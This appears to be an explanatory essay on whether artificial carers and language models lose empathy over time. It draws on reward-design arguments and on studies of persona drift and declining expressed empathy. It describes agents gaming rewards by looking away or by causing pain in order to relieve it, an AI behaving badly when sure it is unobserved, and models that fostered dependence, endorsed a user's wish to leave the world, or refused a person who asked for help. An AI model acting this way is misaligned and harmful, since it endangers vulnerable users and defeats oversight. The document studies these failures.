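Whether the agent responded more weakly to large numbers of victims would depend on how its designer combined their drives. Yoshida and Man gave each agent only one partner. With several partners, the obvious extension is to add up their drives, so that feeding one hungry partner counts the same whether there are two or two thousand. If the designer averaged the drives instead, each partner would count for less as the group grew. Relief worth 10 points with one partner would be worth 1.7 with six, so an agent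 that lost 2 points by helping would no longer help.

### A penalty for suffering is also a reward for not seeing it

Avoidance can arise without a flaw of this kind. An agent can end its distress at another's suffering by helping or by escaping, and Byrnes points out that the simplest escape is to look away and think of something else.

If the reward in Yoshida and Man's formula depended on the need an agent perceived, the agent could earn more by looking away than by helping. Suppose it perceives its partner's need as 6, and the weight on that need, its gain, is 0.5. Relieving the need earns 3 points, minus perhaps 1 for the effort. Turning away also reduces the perceived need to 0, so it earns the same 3 points without the effort, and looking back would lose them. The gain has not fallen, and raising it would only make looking away more rewarding.

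Their own agents could not escape this way. The program fed the partner's true energy into the reward at every step, and in the later experiments it read the partner's expression whatever the agent did. It also trained the reading skill separately, by comparing the agent's guesses about its own energy with the true value. An agent therefore could not earn reward by learning to misread a hungry partner as a full one.

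Byrnes lists four other ways in which people can keep sympathy from arising while they are still looking:

- They can attend to something about a person that doesn't bring a person to mind, such as a deformity instead of the face.
- They can come to see the person as an enemy.
- They can come to see the person as unimportant.
- They can persuade themselves that the person is doing fine.

The harsh judgments of the victim in Lerner and Simmons's shock experiment may be an example.

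The brain seems to prevent people from escaping distress just by looking away. Byrnes's example is a large spider. If only the sight of it were unpleasant, closing one's eyes would end the distress. He proposes that the brain generalizes before it assigns reward, so believing that a spider is nearby is itself unpleasant. Likewise, people suffer when they believe an absent friend is in pain. An agent built this way could not escape its distress just by leaving the room. It would still gain by not thinking about the friend, or by coming to believe that the friend was all right. The second might be worse for the friend if it led the agent to rule out a visit.

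Byrnes asks why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend, and he gives several reasons. People enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, because others would admire it. Anxiety can seize their attention involuntarily, and love and a general liking for company keep them near their friends. An AI with sympathy alone would have none of these, so on his account it could be more inclined than people to look away.

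The first reason may be fragile. Byrnes debates with himself whether good conduct depends on some chance of getting caught. His pessimist argues that an AI far more capable than people could be sure that nobody would notice its misconduct, and that nothing would then hold it back. His optimist replies that people take pride in honesty even when they are alone, or imagine how Jesus or a cartoon character would see them. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, but only under particular conditions. Hospital staff wash their hands more when observers are present, which gives the pessimist some support.

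All of this is an argument from how rewards work, and nobody has tested it on an agent with a care drive. A simple, fair test would give Yoshida and Man's coupled agents one extra action, closing their eyes, and make their reward depend on the need they see. If Byrnes is right, some agents should learn to close their eyes while their partners starve.

### Sympathy that nothing confirms

An agent could also lose sympathy that its reward function never supported. This possibility comes from a disagreement about whether a care drive is necessary. Beren Millidge argued in Conjecture's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), which he described as speculative, that empathy can arise without one.

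Millidge argues that a brain or an AI can't experience every possible situation, so it must learn to predict how rewarding a new one will be, using an internal description of it. If these descriptions are compact, those for "I am eating" and "she is eating" will overlap heavily. The predictor may therefore treat her meal as rewarding too, even though the reward function is entirely selfish. He calls this proto-empathy and thinks evolution then strengthened it in some cases and weakened it in others, for example toward rivals.

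*Against empathy-by-default* argues that a reward predictor would learn to tell one's own rewards from other people's. Byrnes compares this to learning the difference between tofu and feta, which look alike and can both be picked up with a fork. If tofu tastes good every time and feta tastes bad every time, someone who likes tofu won't keep expecting to like feta. The predictor can likewise learn to distinguish eating tofu from seeing a friend eat it, since only the first is filling. Byrnes accepts that some feeling may spill over at first, so a baby who enjoys hugs might briefly feel good about seeing someone else hugged. But the expected reward doesn't arrive, and the predictor corrects its error.

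Suppose an artificial agent gets a reward of 10 for relieving its own discomfort. Because a patient's discomfort resembles its own, the agent initially estimates that relieving the patient's is worth 4, but the reward function actually gives nothing for helping the patient. Helping carries a penalty of 2, and each time the agent helps, its estimate falls by a fifth.

| Encounter | Estimated worth of helping | Does the agent help? |
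|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.6 | Yes |
| 4 | 2.05 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.6 | No |

Rest would not restore the agent's help, because no response was recovering in the meantime. This distinguishes the decline from rapid habituation, which it looks like to an observer. It doesn't resemble avoidance either, since the agent looked at every patient. If its designers had watched only the first four encounters, they might have concluded that the agent cared.

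Several readers defended some version of Millidge's view in the comments. One thought that the best way to predict other people is to simulate their situation in one's own mind, and that doing so makes one feel some of what they feel. Byrnes agrees that people simulate each other but denies that this makes them kind. Another reader gave an example that supports Byrnes, in which someone who turns a losing game around may picture the opponent's dismay clearly and chuckle at it.

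Another reply was that sympathy might keep being rewarded, because in a close community, especially for a child, other people's well-being often predicts one's own. Byrnes answered that people drop habits when the circumstances that supported them change. For example, he did not drive as a child, when it was illegal, but started as soon as he was old enough. Matthew Barnett, also in the comments, suggested that people turn some useful habits into moral principles, which keeps them from abandoning those habits overnight. Byrnes replied that wearing shoes that fit is usually useful, but nobody thinks it is wicked to wear shoes that don't. He takes this as a sign that people have an innate drive to follow social norms in particular.

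Byrnes also concedes that false alarms can last when responding to them takes little effort. If a flash in the corner of the eye comes before a punch one time in 50, it is worth tensing the stomach every time, and the brain should be slow to unlearn the habit. So spillover alone may be enough to keep people wincing at another's injury. Helping takes more time and effort, though, so an agent would have more reason to unlearn a false alarm that prompts it to help.

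Neither side has tested this experimentally. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents fit Byrnes's view, since seeing a partner's state never led them to help. But the agents were tiny programs, and the researchers did not design them to describe themselves and their partners in similar terms, as Millidge's mechanism requires. Both sides agree that lasting human empathy probably needs some further mechanism. When Byrnes first objected, he took Millidge's answer, which he found vague, to be that evolution had supplied something to stop the correction. A designer can more safely assume that sympathy will last only if the reward function keeps rewarding it.

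### Keep learning or stop?

Unlearning happens only if the agent keeps learning, so a designer might train an agent until it responds well to people in need and then freeze those responses. Byrnes thinks this replaces one problem with another, and in his 2026 notes he calls it the visceral reaction updating dilemma. A visceral reaction is a trained sense that something is good or bad, as opposed to a belief about the facts. The agent learns these reactions from some source of labels, such as human judgments of what is honest or kind.

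If the labels keep updating the reactions, the labels may eventually stop matching what the designer intended. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once someone optimizes for it. Suppose the labels come from patients' reports of how comfortable they are. These reports work well until the agent finds a drug that makes patients report comfort while their illness gets worse. Continued training would then teach the agent to prefer the drug.

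If the updates stop, the world and the agent's understanding of it still change. Suppose the agent learned to recognize pain from faces and voices and respond to it, and years later many patients communicate through a device. The frozen reaction is as strong as ever, but these patients no longer trigger it. In the chain from need to help, noticing has failed even though the gain is intact. Byrnes thinks an agent may change its concepts enough to cause this just by thinking.

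He describes a similar dilemma about values. Locking in the belief that torture is bad prevents some moral progress and may make the agent brittle when circumstances change, but without locking in anything, the designer can't predict what the agent will want later.

Byrnes finds both branches unacceptable, and says he used to reject each plan because of one branch and then its replacement because of the other. He now leans toward letting the reactions update, as they do in people. He hopes a capable AI would use foresight to protect its values, and he would prefer an AI that advises people to one that acts on its own, since this would postpone some of the changes. Relying on foresight would require the AI to notice the drift while it still cares enough to resist. The gradual changes at NASA before the Challenger launch are a warning, because competent people examined and accepted each step.

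### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct protection against habituation is a fixed gain, like Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5, but the gain has to be set correctly. Byrnes expects that very strong sympathy would turn an AI into a ruthless maximizer of pleasure, which might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Very weak sympathy would have no effect. He infers that some range in between must work, but doesn't know where it is. Too much sympathy for one person can also lead an agent to help that person at someone else's expense, or to relieve their suffering now in a way that harms them later.

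A fixed gain would also preserve any mistake about whom to care for. Byrnes worries about an AI that is indifferent to people, and about one that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears. He would start with detectors for human faces and speech, which engineers already know how to build. A fixed gain would rule out the useful kind of habituation, in which fear fades and care improves. A designer could let alarm fade and hold concern steady, but only by giving the agent separate signals for the two, which Yoshida and Man's single coupled drive doesn't have.

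Holding the gain steady does not prevent avoidance, so Byrnes suggests also making it at least somewhat rewarding to pay attention to people. The more distressing the suffering is to watch, the larger this reward must be. Suppose that watching a patient in pain lowers the agent's reward by 3 points a minute. With a bonus of 2 points a minute for paying attention, the agent still loses 1 and does better to look away, but with a bonus of 4 it does better to keep watching.

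The form of the bonus matters as well as its size. If the agent earns 4 points a minute for attending to any patient, curing this one raises its net reward from 1 point a minute to 4. If it earns them only for attending to patients in pain, a cure ends the bonus, so the agent earns more by watching without helping. A general bonus avoids this problem, but the agent might then prefer the company of cheerful patients because they bring no penalty.

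Rewarding actual relief seems the best answer to both problems, because the reward would depend on the patient's condition, whatever the agent sees or believes, and the agent would gain nothing by looking away. The reward also needs a penalty for when pain begins. Without one, an agent that earned 10 points for each pain it relieved could earn more by hurting people first. In Yoshida and Man's formula, the agent loses points when its partner's need rises and earns them back when the need falls. Causing a need of 10 and then removing it therefore earns nothing overall, or slightly less than nothing if later rewards count for a little less.

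An artificial carer would have difficulty finding out how the patient is. In the first simulations, the program gave the agent this information directly, which no hospital can do. The agents that read expressions could learn from their own, because the researchers gave every agent the same link between energy and expression. A machine without a human body can't learn what a grimace means in this way. Byrnes suggests that engineers could let an AI learn about human emotions by watching people, then find and label the relevant concepts inside it. But the engineers would face the same choice between updating those labels and freezing them. Patients can also hide or exaggerate what they feel, and Byrnes notes that caring about someone's well-being gives that person a way to manipulate the carer.

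## Language models: what has been measured over long conversations and further training

Agents with a coupled care drive exist only in small simulations, but people already bring their troubles to large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and they write replies one token at a time. No accepted test can show whether they feel anything, but researchers can measure expressed empathy, meaning how caring a reply seems to a reader, and check whether the reply helps.

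Expressed empathy is a poor guide to feeling, even in people. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues found that people who reported feeling empathy systematically failed to put it into words. In blinded comparisons, readers often judge replies from language models more empathic than replies from people. Someone who feels concern can therefore sound colder than a program that may feel nothing, so a change in a model's tone isn't evidence of a change in any inner state.

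### Three places where a change could occur

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text, and companies usually keep them fixed while people use the model. A reply also depends on the text the model receives, which includes the operator's instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far. If a thousand strangers open with the same message about a bereavement under the same system prompt, the model computes the same probabilities for its reply, and the replies differ only because the program picks at random among likely tokens. On average, the thousandth stranger gets as warm a reply as the first. A nurse can't start afresh in this way, because her brain changes a little with every patient.

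Warmth can still change in three places:

- Within a conversation, the text that the model receives grows with every message. The effect ends when the user starts a new conversation.
- Some products store notes about a user and add them to later conversations. If a stored note describes a woman as impatient with sympathy, the replies may be brisk from the start the next time she writes.
- Further training changes the weights, so it can change the replies to everyone.

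Only stored notes and further training can cause drift, because their effects outlast the conversation. Some donors respond less strongly to large numbers of victims, and a model could do the same in its first reply, without any of these routes. The experiments below don't test for this, because each concerns one user's situation.

### Ten turns with an instruction to be kind

Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *From Measurement to Expertise*, compared conversations of two, six and ten turns. They tested three versions each of two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (8 billion weights) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion). The first version was the unchanged model. The second had a long system prompt that described how much empathy to express and how. The third had an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on empathetic conversations while the original weights stayed frozen.

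The team scored each conversation from 0 to 1 in two ways. They trained a scoring program, partly on real users' ratings, and they also asked GPT-4o, a larger language model, to act as a judge. These are the average scores for conversations about distressing, social or personal situations:

| Version | Llama, trained scorer | Llama, GPT-4o | Phi, trained scorer | Phi, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
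| Unchanged | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| System prompt | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Adapter | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The models with a system prompt expressed less empathy as conversations got longer, and Phi's scores fell more than Llama's. The unchanged models had the lowest scores and the largest declines, while the adapters' scores stayed nearly the same. Shayegani and colleagues call the loss of the system prompt's effect dramatic, but they show it only in a chart, without giving a number.

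They suggest two causes. The instructions make up a shrinking share of the text as the conversation grows, so they have less influence on each reply. Each cooler reply then becomes part of the text that shapes the next one, which pulls the conversation further from the instructions. An adapter avoids the first problem because its effect is in the weights, which stay the same however long the conversation gets.

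But the scoring favored the adapters. Two of the researchers defined good empathy for each kind of conversation, and GPT-4o rewrote conversations to fit. The team trained the adapters on these rewritten conversations, and some of the scorers on conversations of the same kind. So the adapters' scores partly show that they had learned the style the scorers preferred. A general version of the trained scorer agreed only moderately with real users' ratings (a correlation of 0.43), and the team acknowledges that people still need to judge the adapters' replies.

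One of their examples also shows why a model can express less empathy without being less helpful. They gave all three versions the same conversation about a cancer diagnosis, in which every earlier reply had been empathetic. The user then asked how a type of immunotherapy drug works, and all three versions answered. The unchanged model explained the drugs and advised the user to consult a doctor, the version with the system prompt added some reassurance, and the adapter version surrounded the explanation with encouragement. Conversations about illness often move from shock to practical matters, so some of the fall in expressed empathy may result from the user's change of subject.

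### What users noticed

Scores from a program substitute for the opinion of the person in the conversation. For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected those opinions from 109 employees of a large technology company. The employees held 695 conversations over about four weeks, mostly about their own work, writing and personal problems. Each used one of four systems based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2, without knowing which. After each conversation, they rated every reply for empathy from 1 to 5, or marked empathy as irrelevant to it.

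The average conversation had ten turns, and users thought empathy applied to only 46% of them. A single reply that users rated as poor was associated with a 0.66-point lower rating for the whole conversation, after controlling for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer, averaging 11.7 turns compared with 9.5 for those without one.

That difference in length could arise without any decline in empathy. If every reply has the same 3% chance of being poor, the chance of at least one poor reply is 14% in a conversation of five turns and 37% in one of 15 turns. Poor replies can also make a conversation longer. One user who asked for help preparing for a backpacking trip had to complain four times before getting a usable plan. To detect a decline, researchers would have to compare early and late replies to similar messages.

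Users did complain that empathy was present in early turns and diminished later. Shayegani and colleagues, who analyzed most of the same conversations, list this among the common comments. The comments were optional, so they don't show how often this happened. But users rated GPT-4 with a system prompt that encouraged empathy 0.35 points higher overall than plain GPT-4. So the instructions still made a difference over conversations of ordinary length, at least in a model much larger than Llama-3-8B.

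### The same comfort every time

Users may also tire of a model even if its replies stay equally warm. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) reports that language models gave advice in 64–89% of their turns and asked questions in 25–34%, while people asked questions in 42%. When a model used a tactic in one turn, it was much more likely to use it again in the next. People showed little of this tendency.

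*MATE* (Hong, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 82 participants, in which general validation and formulaic phrases came across as hollow over several turns. The team then instructed the model to critique its own replies. Its replies became more natural, but it also agreed with users more, sometimes without enough regard for what they had disclosed.

*EmoHarbor* (2026) tested emotional support in conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users. One model, Doubao-Pro, scored slightly lower on every measure as conversations went on, and its replies became much more repetitive. Simulated users could leave when the support was not working, so the late turns come from conversations that had gone well enough to last. This can hide part of a decline, as it can when studies measure only the nurses who stay in the job.

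Comforting phrases would become less effective with repetition because the user habituates to them. Someone who reads "that sounds really hard" for the eighth time may feel less understood than the first time, even though a new reader would find the sentence just as kind. A study that asks outsiders to rate single replies would miss this.

### Does attention to the instructions run out?

Attention is the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. For every new token, the model divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens so far. If it divided attention evenly, 200 tokens of instructions would get half of it in a 400-token text and 2.5% in an 8,000-token text. Real models divide it unevenly, so these figures show only the direction of the change.

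*Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) combines three signs of decline into a "Fatigue Index", calculated for each token. The index gives 40% of its weight to the loss of attention to the prompt, 35% to how far the model's certainty about the next token departs from a healthy range, and 25% to how far its internal state has moved since the end of the prompt. The researchers call "fatigue" an analogy and warn against taking it literally.

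The study covered nine open models with 1 billion to 13 billion weights, but most of the tests used one with 2.7 billion. That model answered questions from three standard collections, producing 27,405 texts of up to 120 tokens, or fewer than 100 words. The index rose as each text got longer, and texts with a higher index contained more repetition (correlations of 0.82 to 0.86). In a separate test, the model's attention to the prompt was almost zero when the text before the answer was 1,446 tokens long, but considerably higher when it was 192.

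These results support the proposed mechanism less than they seem to. When the team used each sign alone to pick out the most repetitive texts, loss of attention scored 0.31, worse than chance (0.5), while the other two signs did well. The team still gives attention the most weight because it should govern whether a model follows instructions, but the experiments mainly measured repetition. Evidence at the front of the prompt also received five to ten times as much attention as evidence in the middle or at the end, so attention didn't simply favor recent text.

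The index can't be applied directly to today's leading models. Outsiders can't compute it for closed models, because it requires access to their internal workings. The team set its thresholds for the small models it tested and did not test dialogue. Size also had no simple effect. Below 3 billion weights, models trained to follow instructions declined faster than models without that training, but at about 7 billion the pattern reversed. At 13 billion, one chat model collapsed into stock refusals, a failure of help as well as tone, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger.

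Larger models do show the behavior that the mechanism is supposed to explain. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes research in which models moved away from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and the researchers suggested that attention decay contributed. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) identifies the model in that research as LLaMA-2-70B, which was talking to a copy of itself. It had about five times as many weights as the largest model in the fatigue study, though it is also old now.

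### Slipping out of character

Researchers call this movement away from an assigned or trained character "persona drift". It can end with the conversation or earlier, so "drift" here does not necessarily mean a lasting change.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three open models with 27 billion to 70 billion weights as each played 275 roles, such as a consultant, a hermit and a ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activity across the roles from the activity of its ordinary assistant character. The result is a direction in the model's activity, and the model's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character at any moment.

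Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each type of subject. Readings stayed in the normal range when the simulated users asked for help with code or writing, but fell steadily when they worked through emotional problems or pressed the model to discuss its own nature.

Conversation length was probably not the main cause. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reading, but only about 10% of the change since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just written. In one conversation where the user had begun by assigning the model a criminal role, a series of practical questions brought the reading back to normal, so a model may need only a different kind of question to recover, rather than the night's sleep a tired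 nurse needs.

The emotional conversations also didn't make the models colder. In one, a simulated user confided a traumatic experience to Qwen 3 32B and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen's replies became more intimate, promising to stay with the user forever, but they did not encourage contact with others and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Llama 3.3 70B responded to another distressed user by endorsing a wish to leave the world behind. These replies might have scored highly on a measure that counted only warm phrases, although they were dangerous to the user.

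The team reduced the problem by setting a minimum for the reading. If the minimum is 10 and the reading falls to 7, the program adds 3 along the assistant direction. It leaves a reading of 12 unchanged. This reduced harmful replies to requests for harmful role-play by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on tests that included math and emotional intelligence. In the replayed emotional conversations, the models still offered support but suggested that the user also turn to other people. The three models were not among the most capable at the time, and the users were simulated, so real conversations could go differently.

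*ContextEcho* (2026) covers more capable models but a less emotional subject. It measured 23 models from ten organizations in long programming sessions, one of which ran to 9,643 steps. Some models changed almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. For a subset of the models, the researchers traced most of the change to the model's self-description and tone. Replacing earlier text with a summary, as programs often do to shorten long sessions, did not reliably reset the change. If a summary can carry a change forward within a session, stored notes could in principle carry one into the next conversation.

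### Further training can make a model warmer or colder

The adapters offer the clearest evidence here that further training can change expressed empathy. Three passes through the training conversations raised Llama's score for distressing situations from 0.27 to 0.87 on the trained scorer, and the change was present from the first reply. GPT-4o also rewrote the same conversations to be unempathetic, and the researchers used these versions as low-scoring examples when training their scorers. Training an adapter on them would presumably have produced a colder model, since the direction of the change depended on the examples.

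A company could cause such a change without intending to. Suppose it trains a support model to resolve complaints in fewer turns. If sympathetic replies tend to keep users talking, training would favor brisker ones, and every user would get them. Sending the model fewer distressed users would not restore its warmth, so the company would have to retrain it. This resembles the artificial agent that unlearned sympathy because its reward function never supported it.

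Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Chen and others, who used directions in a model's activity to detect shifts in character after further training, including a greater tendency to flatter users, and proposed counteracting them during training. The adapter and persona experiments don't show whether training on large amounts of suffering would by itself make a model less caring. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on conversations with distressed people and another on ordinary conversations, rewarding both in the same way. They would then send both copies the same new messages from people in trouble. Some readers would rate the tone of the replies, and others would judge whether the advice was sound.

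### Is AI support free of emotional fatigue?

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, claim that language models can give consistent emotional support "without running the risk of emotional fatigue". They gave 11 models tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4o scored 80% on a test of understanding emotions in short scenarios, while psychology students averaged 71%. On the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, which asks about people's own emotional responses, it scored 14 and students about 44. Williams and Rosman argue that understanding emotions well while sharing them little makes support consistent.

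The questionnaire score is difficult to interpret because a model's answers about its feelings reflect what it learned to write about itself. The tests also could not have detected fatigue, because the researchers ran each one in a separate chat to keep earlier sessions from affecting the results. This is a sensible way to compare models, but it excludes the long exposure that tires a human carer.

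The claim that a model is consistent is partly right when its weights are fixed. The model doesn't get tired from work, and earlier conversations can't affect its reply to a new user unless they reach it through training or stored text. But the claim fails within long conversations, where instructions to be kind can lose their effect and the model can slip into a worse character.

A model's responses can be consistent without being helpful. One participant in SENSE-7 described guilt and heartbreak over suing a sister. The model replied that it was sorry but couldn't help, and recommended a mental health professional or someone the user trusted. The participant called this "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'". Suh and colleagues describe this reply as the model's default in such cases, so another user in the same situation would probably have received it too.
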